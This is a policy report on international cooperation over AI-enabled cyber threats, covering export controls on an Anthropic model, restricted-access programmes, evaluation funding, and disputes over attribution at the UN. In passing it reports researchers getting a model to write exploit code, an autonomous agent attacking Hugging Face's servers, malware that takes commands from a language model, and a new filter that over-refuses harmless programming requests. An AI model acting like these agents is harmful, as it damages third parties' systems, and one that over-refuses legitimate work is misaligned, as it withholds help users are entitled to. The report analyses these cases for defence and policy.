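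The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Officials at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. When the company later examined the report, it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. If it is right, the order withheld only capabilities that foreigners could get elsewhere.

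Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations and was still discussing foreign partners with the government on 30 June, when the controls ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

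The episode changed the argument in Europe from who gets access to who can take it away. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described it as a wake-up call about technological dependence. At a July event recorded in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, the French ambassador for digital affairs, Clara Chappaz, spoke of AI systems that a unilateral decision can switch off "from one hour to the other". The European Commission's plan of the same month includes contingency measures for losing access to a model. Joint evaluations need such measures too, because any outside test of Fable 5 under way on 12 June would have stopped that evening, and the testers could not have recorded the reason.

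### Does restriction buy time, and for whom?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, because patching takes time. *Policy Pulse* reports that over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it, so a general release could have let attackers find and use the same ones. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and predicts that many other developers will have comparable models within six to twelve months.

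Chatham House objected in June that most decision-makers outside the programme lacked "the right data, tools or networks" to prepare for the next crisis. In its view, keeping regulators from understanding the new capabilities does little to reduce their uncertainty. It also doubted that aligning with the United States or China would make a country safe, since an ally has no guarantee of getting the best model in an emergency.

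Both arguments can be partly right, because the programme protects some software much better than the rest. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits, including people in countries that never had the model. But nobody in Glasswing is checking the code that an Indonesian bank or a Peruvian ministry wrote for itself. Those organisations had to wait for a model they could get, and it became available to attackers at the same time.

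Those without early access did not wait long. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher had already used Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model from July, to find new flaws in real software. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK institute found comparable to Mythos 5 on several tests, became downloadable in November. Measured to that date, the April partners had a head start of about seven months and the June partners about five. This supports restricting access as a way to gain a few months, but it also makes the choice of who gets those months more important.

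Governments could have received more information without getting access to the model. The UK institute published its evaluation in April, and Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. A confidential briefing on which kinds of systems the model broke into most easily would have helped a government without access decide what to repair first.

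### Who can check a company's claims

A government without access might turn to independent researchers, but few of them can test the strongest models, and the money for such work is scarce. The Paris Peace Forum consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and collected the commitments that donors had made public. Some of the largest are these:

| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
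|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $330 million | All AI-risk grants up to 2023 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $204 million | Money directed to reducing AI risk, up to June 2026 |
| Hewlett Foundation, Cyber Initiative | $160 million | Cybersecurity grants from 2014 to 2023, when it ended |
| Hewlett Foundation, new initiative | $100 million | Pledge for 2026 to 2031, including protection of infrastructure from AI-enabled threats |
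| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | First commitments in 2023, from four AI companies and several donors |

These amounts include both past grants and promises, and they cover different periods, so adding them up would be misleading. Most went to AI safety or to cybersecurity, and very little to research on both. The AI Safety Fund covers both, but part of its money comes from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models its researchers might want to test.

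The white paper states that about one dollar goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security for every 400 invested in making AI more capable. According to a note, this ratio compares roughly 200 million dollars a year with "hundreds of billions", but even 200 billion would make it 1,000 to one. The comparison also leaves out government institutes and companies' own safety work, which would narrow the gap. The imbalance is certainly large, but the number 400 should not go into a joint assessment.

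Public money only partly fills the gap. Germany and Japan have built up institutes to evaluate models, but these do not pay for outside research. The UK does fund outside research, and some of its grants are open to foreigners. Funding is also slow. One American donor told the Forum that it takes at least five months to get from a call for proposals to payment. The UK institute estimates that models' cyber time horizon, the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, doubles in slightly less time than that.

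Even with funding, a team needs access to a model, which the developer can withdraw at any time, and enough computing power to avoid understating what the model can do. The Forum has an interest in describing a shortage because it hopes to help direct new money into this field. However, the European Commission, which has no such interest, also found that most external evaluation of advanced models takes place outside the EU and that European organisations know little about how developers grant access.

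### Sharing a finding without the secret

Several techniques let a government or company share part of what it knows. The simplest is an aggregated report, in which each participant gives its figures to a coordinator who publishes only the total. Glasswing's 10,000 flaws are a figure of this kind, which shows readers the scale but not whose software was at fault. Aggregation protects contributors poorly when there are few of them. If two countries report 140 incidents between them, the one that reported 60 knows that the other reported 80. A suspicious state could also doubt that everyone counted in the same way or reported their worst cases.

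Another approach is to let a third party see the secret and publish a conclusion, but it is hard to find someone whom all sides trust. The UK institute's work on Mythos Preview may satisfy Canada, but Chinese officials could point out that Britain shares intelligence with the United States and that Anthropic chose what to hand over. It also matters who announces the result. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards on Fable 5 were "extraordinarily strong". That report comes from the company being tested, and CAISI is part of the department that had just barred the model. Two testers from rival countries working side by side would be more convincing, if a developer would give both access.

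Governments can also agree on a set of tests, run them at home and exchange only the scores, so that no model or classified task has to leave the country. But a state could run a test with too little computing power to make its model look harmless, submit a weaker model than the one its hackers use, or train a model on the test questions. Keeping some questions sealed until the day of the test would make it harder to train on them. The problem largely disappears for open-weight models, because the other side can download the same model and repeat the test.

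A shared severity score might work for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would grade a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have identified which of these points they disagreed on. A foreign government would still want to know who did the scoring, since a developer has an incentive to understate the severity of its own failures.

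Delayed disclosure suits software flaws. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, by Sonatype, which sells software security tools, describes how a developer can later prove that it knew of a flaw before revealing it. The developer writes a description, adds a long random number and runs the text through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint at once and the text after the patch is out. Anyone can then run the text through the same function to check that the fingerprints match. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint, and finding a different text that produces it is practically impossible. Sonatype expected the first of Anthropic's delayed disclosures between July and September 2026.

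A matching fingerprint proves that the description existed on the day of publication, but not that the flaw was serious or that the developer published fingerprints for everything it found. A suspicious state would worry most about the months in between, when the developer or its government could have used the flaw.

### What incident response teams already exchange

Computer emergency response teams, which deal with break-ins for governments, companies and universities, have shared sensitive information across borders for decades. Hundreds of them, from more than 100 countries, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. They send one another the network addresses that attackers use, samples and fingerprints of malicious files, early warnings about flaws, and requests to disconnect machines used in attacks. Colour labels mark how widely each message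 may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

Cybersecurity teams that do not fully trust each other can still share technical information about threats, because the recipient can often check it. Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Australian teams belong to the same Asia-Pacific network, which holds a joint exercise every year. A team that receives a suspicious address can search its own logs for it, whatever it thinks of the sender, but it cannot check an estimate that AI-enabled attacks will double in the same way.

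Political disputes still interrupt these exchanges. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Arrangements for AI incidents are also much less developed. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it studied had reasonably stable ways to report such incidents and share near misses.

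An AI developer's evidence also doesn't fit well into the usual messages. A hospital searching its logs can do little with a prompt or a customer account, which may also be confidential. A more useful warning would leave out the prompt and give the address the agent connected from, the time, and the commands it ran. Some response teams are building closer ties with developers. Business Today (2026) describes reported meetings between Anthropic and India's national team, and CPO Magazine reports that South Korea's internet security agency has confirmed it is joining Glasswing. If OpenAI had had such a contact in Australia, it could have sent its Medicare warning there instead of to a public mailbox.

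## Why governments read the same evidence differently

How worried a government should be about AI depends partly on what it counts as harm, who its rivals are and what has already gone wrong at home, so technical checks alone cannot settle the question. By July 2026, the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign and Hugging Face's account of the intrusion into its servers were all public. Yet when the UN's Global Mechanism held its first full meeting in New York that month, dozens of governments named very different dangers as the main threats in cyberspace.

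### What each government named, blamed and asked for

Six senior officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, had already warned on 22 June that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and that frontier models would soon exceed what industry expected. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They did not blame any state. They asked company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit access to critical systems, rehearse for break-ins and use AI in their own defence.

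This shared assessment is limited. It gives a rough date for the change but no probabilities, estimate of the harm or test results. It also makes no recommendations for the five governments themselves, which probably made it easier to sign. The officials urged organisations to defend themselves with AI ten days after the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of the other four countries, from Anthropic's newest models.

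The other positions in the table come from the *EU Statement* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026). The UN source is a set of transcripts made by speech recognition.

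| Speaker, 2026 | Main threats named | Whom it blamed | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | Faster and larger attacks with AI | No state | Basic security, quick patching, AI for defence |
| European Union, 20 July | AI models that exploit zero-days, ransomware in hospitals, criminals working for states | Russia | Accountability, and joint work on protecting health care |
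| United States, 21 July | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Unnamed UN members, and Iran | States to keep to the norms they have already agreed |
| Russia, 21 July | Interference in internal affairs, technology companies working for spy agencies, hidden backdoors | NATO and "the West" | Proof before accusations, and satellite operators that obey local law |
| China, 21 and 22 July | Military use of cyberspace and AI, exclusion from technology, rule-making by small groups | "A certain country" | Respect for digital sovereignty, and global standards for testing large models |
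| African Group, 20 July | Ransomware, damage to supply chains and undersea cables, disinformation, misuse of AI | No state | A UN fund, fellowships and training |
| Philippines, chair of the South-East Asian group ASEAN, 21 July | Ransomware, espionage, misuse of new technology | No state | Faster information sharing and help suited to each country |
| Colombia, 20 July | Misuse of AI, attacks on AI systems, ransomware | No state | Practical tools and stronger defences |

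The American delegate did not mention AI, although two US agencies had signed the Five Eyes statement a month earlier. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate wanted the forum to build on existing agreements rather than search for "gaps that do not exist". This fits the earlier American view that AI lay outside the forum's mandate, so the silence is weak evidence about how seriously the US government takes the danger.

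Few governments asked for anything concerning the models themselves. China wanted an international testing system. Türkiye made the most detailed proposal, which included shared risk assessments of AI-enabled threats, care over who gets the most sensitive capabilities, and organised incident reporting. Iran also called for a more shared understanding of threats, but it wanted the forum to deal first with dangers it had raised in earlier talks and other states had kept out of the agreed reports, among them "monopoly in internet governance" and the use of networks for disinformation.

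### Two meanings of security

Cybersecurity usually means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. In diplomacy, Russia, China and several other states prefer the term information security, which also covers content that a state finds threatening. A 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes both countries, lists as a threat the spread of information that harms another state's political system or its moral and cultural life. Under that definition, a foreign news broadcast can be a security incident even if nobody has touched a computer without permission. (Engineers use "information security" in a third sense, for the protection of data, which adds to the confusion.)

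Delegates repeatedly used the wider meaning in July. Russia's delegate complained that satellite internet services had helped to incite protests. Cuba's delegate listed social networks and radio broadcasts among the tools of interference. Iran's delegate listed the removal of accounts by Instagram, X and Telegram alongside attacks on banks and power systems.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, has a similar structure. Its list of risks to cyberspace includes both automated hacking and AI-generated content that could endanger national security or mislead the public. The Five Eyes officials did not discuss such content. A Chinese and a British official could therefore agree that AI has greatly increased the risks in cyberspace, even though the Chinese official is thinking partly of fake videos and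 the British official only of hacking.

The difference also affects statistics. Thailand told the UN that its incidents had risen in 2025, especially those involving "information content security", fraud and attempted intrusions. If two countries each have 600 intrusions and 400 cases of harmful content, the one that counts both will report 1,000 incidents, while the one that counts only intrusions will report 600.

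Democracies worry about content too. Albania described intruders who broke into public institutions and then used Telegram to spread false claims about the damage. Vanuatu, where cyclones and earthquakes are common, pointed out that a forged evacuation notice could send people towards danger. Micronesia shared the concern about disinformation but warned that vague definitions let governments suppress dissent and independent media. A loose enough definition of threatening content would cover both a forged cyclone warning and an opposition leader's speech. This is the best reason to keep the two meanings separate, even though some false content can cause deaths.

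### Leading and trailing in AI

Suppose a test shows that a new American model can take over a well-defended network, and officials in Washington, Beijing and Algiers all accept the result. The official in Washington may conclude that the United States must keep the model away from its rivals and build the next one first. The official in Beijing may conclude that American agencies could use the model against China, and that China needs its own. The official in Algiers may worry that attackers will soon have such models and Algeria's defenders will not.

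US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unusually open about how the country ahead in AI sees safety talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports his statement on 14 May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss safety because of it. He did not think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. Semafor quotes him as calling America the "undisputed leader". On this view, safety talks and staying ahead support each other, but a Chinese reader could easily conclude that the talks were meant to preserve the American lead.

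By contrast, China's position paper of 22 July opposes "technological monopoly or exclusionary arrangements" and declares that "No country should be forced to take sides." Its central idea is digital sovereignty, the right of each country to choose its own AI technologies and suppliers. The accompanying foreign ministry announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents this as the next step after "cyber sovereignty", China's long-standing principle that each state governs its own part of the internet.

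The paper also objects to companies and small groups of countries taking over decisions that belong to governments. It names nobody, but Anthropic's Glasswing programme fits the description. Anthropic also refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The objection suits China's interests because China has been trailing, but governments with no stake in Chinese AI made similar ones. On 21 July France warned of a new divide over who has access to frontier models and who can assess the risks for themselves. Algeria feared that the digital divide would become "a security divide".

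The United States has not become more relaxed as its lead in AI has shrunk. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Washington began to debate whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, meaning that they had used those models' answers to train their own. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the US of double standards.

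Each side also searches the other's products for hidden dangers. Xiao notes that American officials have considered security reviews of Chinese AI models, and that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. A flaw is a backdoor only if someone put it there on purpose, and examining the software rarely shows whether someone did. Each government is likely to assume that a flaw in a rival's product is deliberate and that a flaw in its own is an honest mistake.

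Xiao nevertheless sees both governments moving towards treating AI safety as a strategic issue, and expects them to cooperate most easily against misuse by criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government. Bessent gave the same aim for the May talks. The overlap makes sense because neither the leader nor the follower gains when a criminal gang gets hold of a powerful model.

### Fraud, ransomware and a single cable

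Many countries are less concerned about the most advanced models than about the attacks they already face. In June 2025 criminals encrypted Tonga's national health information system, which held the medical records of the entire population, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Costa Rica cited the attacks of 2022, which showed that ransomware could disrupt the work of the state. Mauritius worried about cloned voices and cryptocurrency scams. In the later United Nations transcript, Ghana's delegate listed fraud, scams and hijacked business email, and recalled the damage to an undersea cable in 2024 that disrupted the country's digital services. Kiribati called protecting its few cables and satellite links "existential".

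A government can accept everything the Five Eyes officials wrote and still have different priorities. Suppose AI makes sabotage of a power grid ten times as likely everywhere. For a small state that few spy agencies care about, the yearly chance might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is still remote. For a large state with hostile hackers already probing its grid, it might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If AI also doubles the number of ransomware attacks, the small state has good reason to spend its money on defending against those.

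Exposure also shapes what governments ask for. Malawi's delegate said the country struggles to respond to a single incident, and even more to a sustained campaign, because it lacks trained staff, forensic tools and steady funding. Indonesia wanted shared early warning and regular exchanges on incident trends. Mexico and Colombia raised attacks on AI systems themselves, a reasonable concern for countries whose hospitals and ministries will run on models built by others. Brazil's delegate said, "We are only as strong as our weakest link", which is the argument Hirshleifer made about shared protection. If this is right, it is in rich countries' own interest to pay for some of this help.

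National figures can make exposure look greater or smaller than it is. Albania reported more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026 and nine confirmed incidents. Its delegate used the first figure to show how intense the threat was, but the two figures together could equally mean that the defences were working, or that most attempts were automated scans that every network receives.

Rich and poor countries differ, but they share some concerns. Germany, New Zealand and Latvia also complained of ransomware, and the chair listed ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure among the common themes when summing up the debate on 21 July. These are probably the subjects on which governments with very different AI industries could most easily compare experiences.

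### Volt Typhoon and the National Time Service Center

Governments can disagree widely about attribution, the judgement of who carried out an operation. Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of hackers who broke into the networks of US power, water, transport and communications organisations. In February 2024 American agencies and their Five Eyes partners published an advisory attributing the intrusions to the Chinese state. They had found that the hackers kept access to some networks for at least five years, mostly by using the networks' own administrative tools, which leave fewer traces than malicious software. Because many of the targets held little worth stealing, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a crisis.

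The agencies have stronger evidence of the intrusions than of their purpose, which they inferred from the choice of targets. American accounts also differ on how serious the problem still is. Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, told a New York conference that the agencies had succeeded against some of the Chinese campaigns, and The Record reports the NSA's view that Volt Typhoon had failed to keep its foothold. But *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), written for the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, describes the hackers as still placing themselves in power grids and water plants. The hackers may have returned, or the agencies may have removed only those they could find.

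China denies any link to the hacking group Volt Typhoon, and its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports in 2024 to support that denial. According to TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon is actually a CIA asset, China claims*, the third repeated the claim that the group was an American asset used to discredit China. Part of the argument relied on a study of a ransomware group by ThreatMon, an American security company. The Chinese centre cited an anonymous insider to claim that ThreatMon had withdrawn the study under pressure from US intelligence. According to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims about US interfering*, ThreatMon replied that this completely misrepresented its changes to the study. The reply undercuts part of China's argument but doesn't prove the American claim that China is behind the group.

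Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials, at a secret meeting in December 2024, linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission, but the remarks were indirect and ambiguous, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The two governments may therefore agree privately on more than they admit, but governments that were not at the meeting, such as those of Brazil and Indonesia, cannot rely on remarks they did not hear.

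China makes a very similar accusation in return. In the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026), *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, recalls that the Ministry of State Security announced in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center. The centre keeps China's official time, on which power grids, banks and telephone networks rely. In a detailed account, the ministry said the attackers exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to access employees' phones from 2022, then used stolen passwords and 42 hacking tools.

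The Chinese foreign ministry treats the case as preparation for large-scale sabotage, which is what Washington alleges about Volt Typhoon. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, complained that the US had never responded, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). The NSA's past use of a Windows flaw makes such an operation plausible, but nobody outside China has confirmed this one, and American silence doesn't show whether the charge is true.

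On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY. *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (The News International, 2026) lists NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve among the alleged targets. *又来翻炒！美声称司法部、美联储等机构遭“中国黑客”攻击，中方严词驳斥* (姜, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a sworn statement dated the intrusions back to at least 2018. Lin replied on 27 August that the American statement "lacks factual evidence". A sworn statement carries more weight than a press release because lying to a court is a crime, but judges normally approve such seizures without hearing from the accused.

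Countries that join an accusation get drawn into the dispute. In July the United States and Paraguay, one of the few states that recognise Taiwan, reported an intrusion into Paraguayan government systems and linked it to China. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026) quotes Lin as urging such countries not to act as "geopolitical tools". A small state with good evidence may reasonably decide not to publish it, to avoid being drawn into such a dispute.

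European governments and Russia disagreed about whether they had discussed the evidence. On 13 July, France accused Russia's security service, the FSB, of more than ten years of attacks. At the UN, Russia's delegate replied that Moscow's accusers had provided no proof, publicly or privately, and had not used the UN's directory of national contacts. Germany answered that it had told Russia through direct channels that the activities were unacceptable. Both accounts may be accurate, because a government can deliver a complaint without sharing the evidence behind it.

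Even a careful reader can get a lopsided picture from honest sources by relying on only one kind. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* openly limits its examples of state misuse to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One example is LameHug, malware that gets commands from a language model once it is inside a network. Ukraine's computer emergency response team found it in July 2025, and investigators linked it to the Russian group APT28. Such articles leave out Western operations, while the Global Times's coverage of state cyber operations is almost entirely about Western ones.

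AI agents will make these disputes harder to resolve. Xiao warns that a government with little time and information could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. Suppose that a Chinese company's research agent entered an American water utility's systems, as OpenAI's agent entered Hugging Face's servers. The utility's logs would show commands from a Chinese address but not who had instructed the agent. After years of warnings about Volt Typhoon, few American officials would initially assume that it was an accident.

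### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Governments also disagree about the overall effect of AI on cyber conflict. Japan told the UN that attackers already hold "an overwhelming advantage". France thought AI had made attacks faster but had not yet fundamentally changed them, while Singapore's delegate thought AI was changing them fundamentally.

Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made a strong case at a July event recorded by the United Nations that attackers have the advantage. AI can find flaws in almost any software, so defenders have many patches to install, and hospitals, schools and town councils lack the money to keep up. Installing patches quickly can be dangerous when the software controls a pipeline. Mistakes are also less serious for attackers, who can try again if their model writes an exploit that doesn't work, whereas a defender's model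 that wrongly shuts down a hospital system may harm patients. An official from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told the same event that agencies had to be able to trust AI before using it in their defences.

The best argument that AI favours defenders is that they can use the same models before attackers do. A software maker can check its full source code before release, and each fix protects everyone who updates. The Singaporean official observed that AI finds weaknesses faster but does not always create new ones, so the supply of old flaws could eventually shrink. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* adds that AI can rewrite old code to remove whole classes of flaw, and describes Project Ire, a Microsoft system that takes suspicious programs apart and blocks malicious ones without human help. The weakness of this argument is that defenders may benefit later than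 attackers. The Five Eyes officials expected AI to improve defence "over time", but they described its help to attackers in the present tense.

A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose software makers disclose 20 serious flaws a month, attackers need 20 days to write an exploit for each, and a country takes 30 days to install each patch. Each flaw leaves the country exposed for 10 days, or 200 days for each month's flaws. If AI then finds four times as many flaws and cuts the time for writing an exploit to one day, the country is exposed for 29 days on each of 80 flaws, or 2,320 days in total.

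A country that installs every patch within two days is exposed for only 80 days in total. That is worse than before, when it always finished before the attackers did. But software makers have also fixed 60 more flaws a month, any of which an attacker might otherwise have found first and used in secret. AI may well be a net benefit for this country, but it is probably a disaster for the slow one. Germany similarly told the UN that the need to patch faster was putting particular strain on small countries with few resources. A single worldwide verdict on whether AI favours attack would hide this difference between fast and slow countries, which matters most for prevention.

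### Whether open-weight models spread danger or defence

The case against publishing a powerful model's weights is that nobody can take them back or keep the safeguards in place. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further. Licences do little to prevent misuse. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. Türkiye's delegate feared that abilities once limited to a few states would reach criminals and terrorists.

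The case for publishing model weights is that defenders need models that nobody can refuse them or switch off, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. Countries outside the early-access programmes can use such models without permission from an American company or the US government. Özcan and colleagues also cite a rise in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although the link to open-weight models is indirect.

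Governments tend to favour AI policies that suit their own industries. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. On 17 July 2026, China issued a plan that encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. But China's safety framework warns that flaws in a shared model can spread to everything built on it. In 2025, a White House adviser spoke of the United States leading the world in open-weight AI. A year later, when Chinese models were close to the frontier, American officials were considering extra security reviews for open-weight systems.

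The disagreement over open weights depends largely on what models each group could get without them. A spy agency or large bank that already has a comparable model gains little from a published one, while a criminal gang or a bank without early access may gain a great deal. Whether the gang or the bank gains more depends on how quickly the bank can find and fix security flaws in its systems, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

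Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in stages, making a model more open only when there is evidence that the developer can manage the risk. For hacking risks, this could give defenders in many countries a few weeks with a model before anyone can download it. But as they point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A government that makes its own developers wait therefore gains little time unless the governments of competing developers do the same.

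## Expert reports written for many governments

Governments are unlikely to let a rival's agencies decide whether open-weight models are too dangerous, or whether AI favours attackers. They may listen to scientists they helped choose, if those scientists work under rules the governments accepted before anyone knew what they would conclude. Climate scientists have written assessments on this basis since 1988, and two international groups now do something similar for AI.

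### How the climate panel reaches an agreed text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess what others have published, in a fixed sequence:

1. Governments agree on an outline, which settles the questions but not the answers.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. An elected bureau picks the authors, looking for expertise and a balance between regions.
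3. The authors assess research that appeared before a cut-off date. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed work and must check the quality of anything else.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have considered every comment.
5. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence normally survives only if no government objects, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support.
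6. The governments accept the long report as a whole, without editing it, and the panel publishes both.

The 2021 volume on physical science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments. Even this much checking can miss an error when the evidence is poor. A chapter in the panel's 2007 report included a claim from a campaign group's report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the panel withdrew in 2010. Much of the best evidence on AI and hacking also comes from outside scientific journals, mostly from companies.

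The authors have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1 per cent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. These terms would work less well for rare disasters. Two governments that put the yearly chance of an attack on a national payment system at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 could both accept "exceptionally unlikely" despite the tenfold difference between their estimates, so an assessment of such an attack would need to give numbers.

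Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to claim later that it never accepted a finding. In 2021 every member government of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, approved a sentence calling it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the planet. Each knew that all the others had approved it, and that the others knew this too.

Approval also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014 delegates deleted several charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, and some governments feared how negotiators would use the groupings. The charts stayed in the long report, which far fewer people read. Delegates would probably also delete a table that sorted cyber attacks by the state behind them.

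Approval also does not oblige a government to stand by the result. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

The panel finished that report 30 months after deciding to write it, which was quick by its standards. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about eightyfold in 30 months.

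### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a faster kind of report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The UN, the OECD, the European Union and 29 nations each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The 2026 report is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references (BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

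A country that "backed" the report had therefore sent an adviser but had not approved the text. Australia's adviser, for example, was Liming Zhu of the national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department adds that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably also makes it easier for governments to support.

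The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* on the blog equitablefutures. A blog is a weak source, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* supports the claim, since its list of participating countries includes China but not the United States. IISD also notes that the secretariat is within the UK AI Security Institute. An official in Beijing or Washington could reasonably ask how far an institute that tests models for the British government can be neutral about them, although the experts had the final say on the text.

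The experts found strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber attacks. They cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. But they could not tell whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall, because its effect is hard to separate from other causes. They also could not tell whether it would help attackers or defenders more. They knew of no attack that an AI system had carried out entirely without human help.

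This account was careful when it appeared on 3 February 2026, but parts of it were out of date within months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had carried out an entire attack on its servers. The statements about what the experts did not know have lasted better, because it is still impossible to separate AI's contribution from other causes using the industry's figures.

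Bengio's team had already concluded that one edition a year was too slow, so it published two shorter "key updates" between the first and second editions. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and the risks they create, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The team can write an update much faster than a full edition because it covers only the subjects that have changed most. No government has to approve the text, so the team can also publish without calling a meeting.

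### The UN's own panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025, adopting the founding resolution without a vote. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses existing research and writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with briefs on single topics when it sees a need. It also updates governments on its work up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

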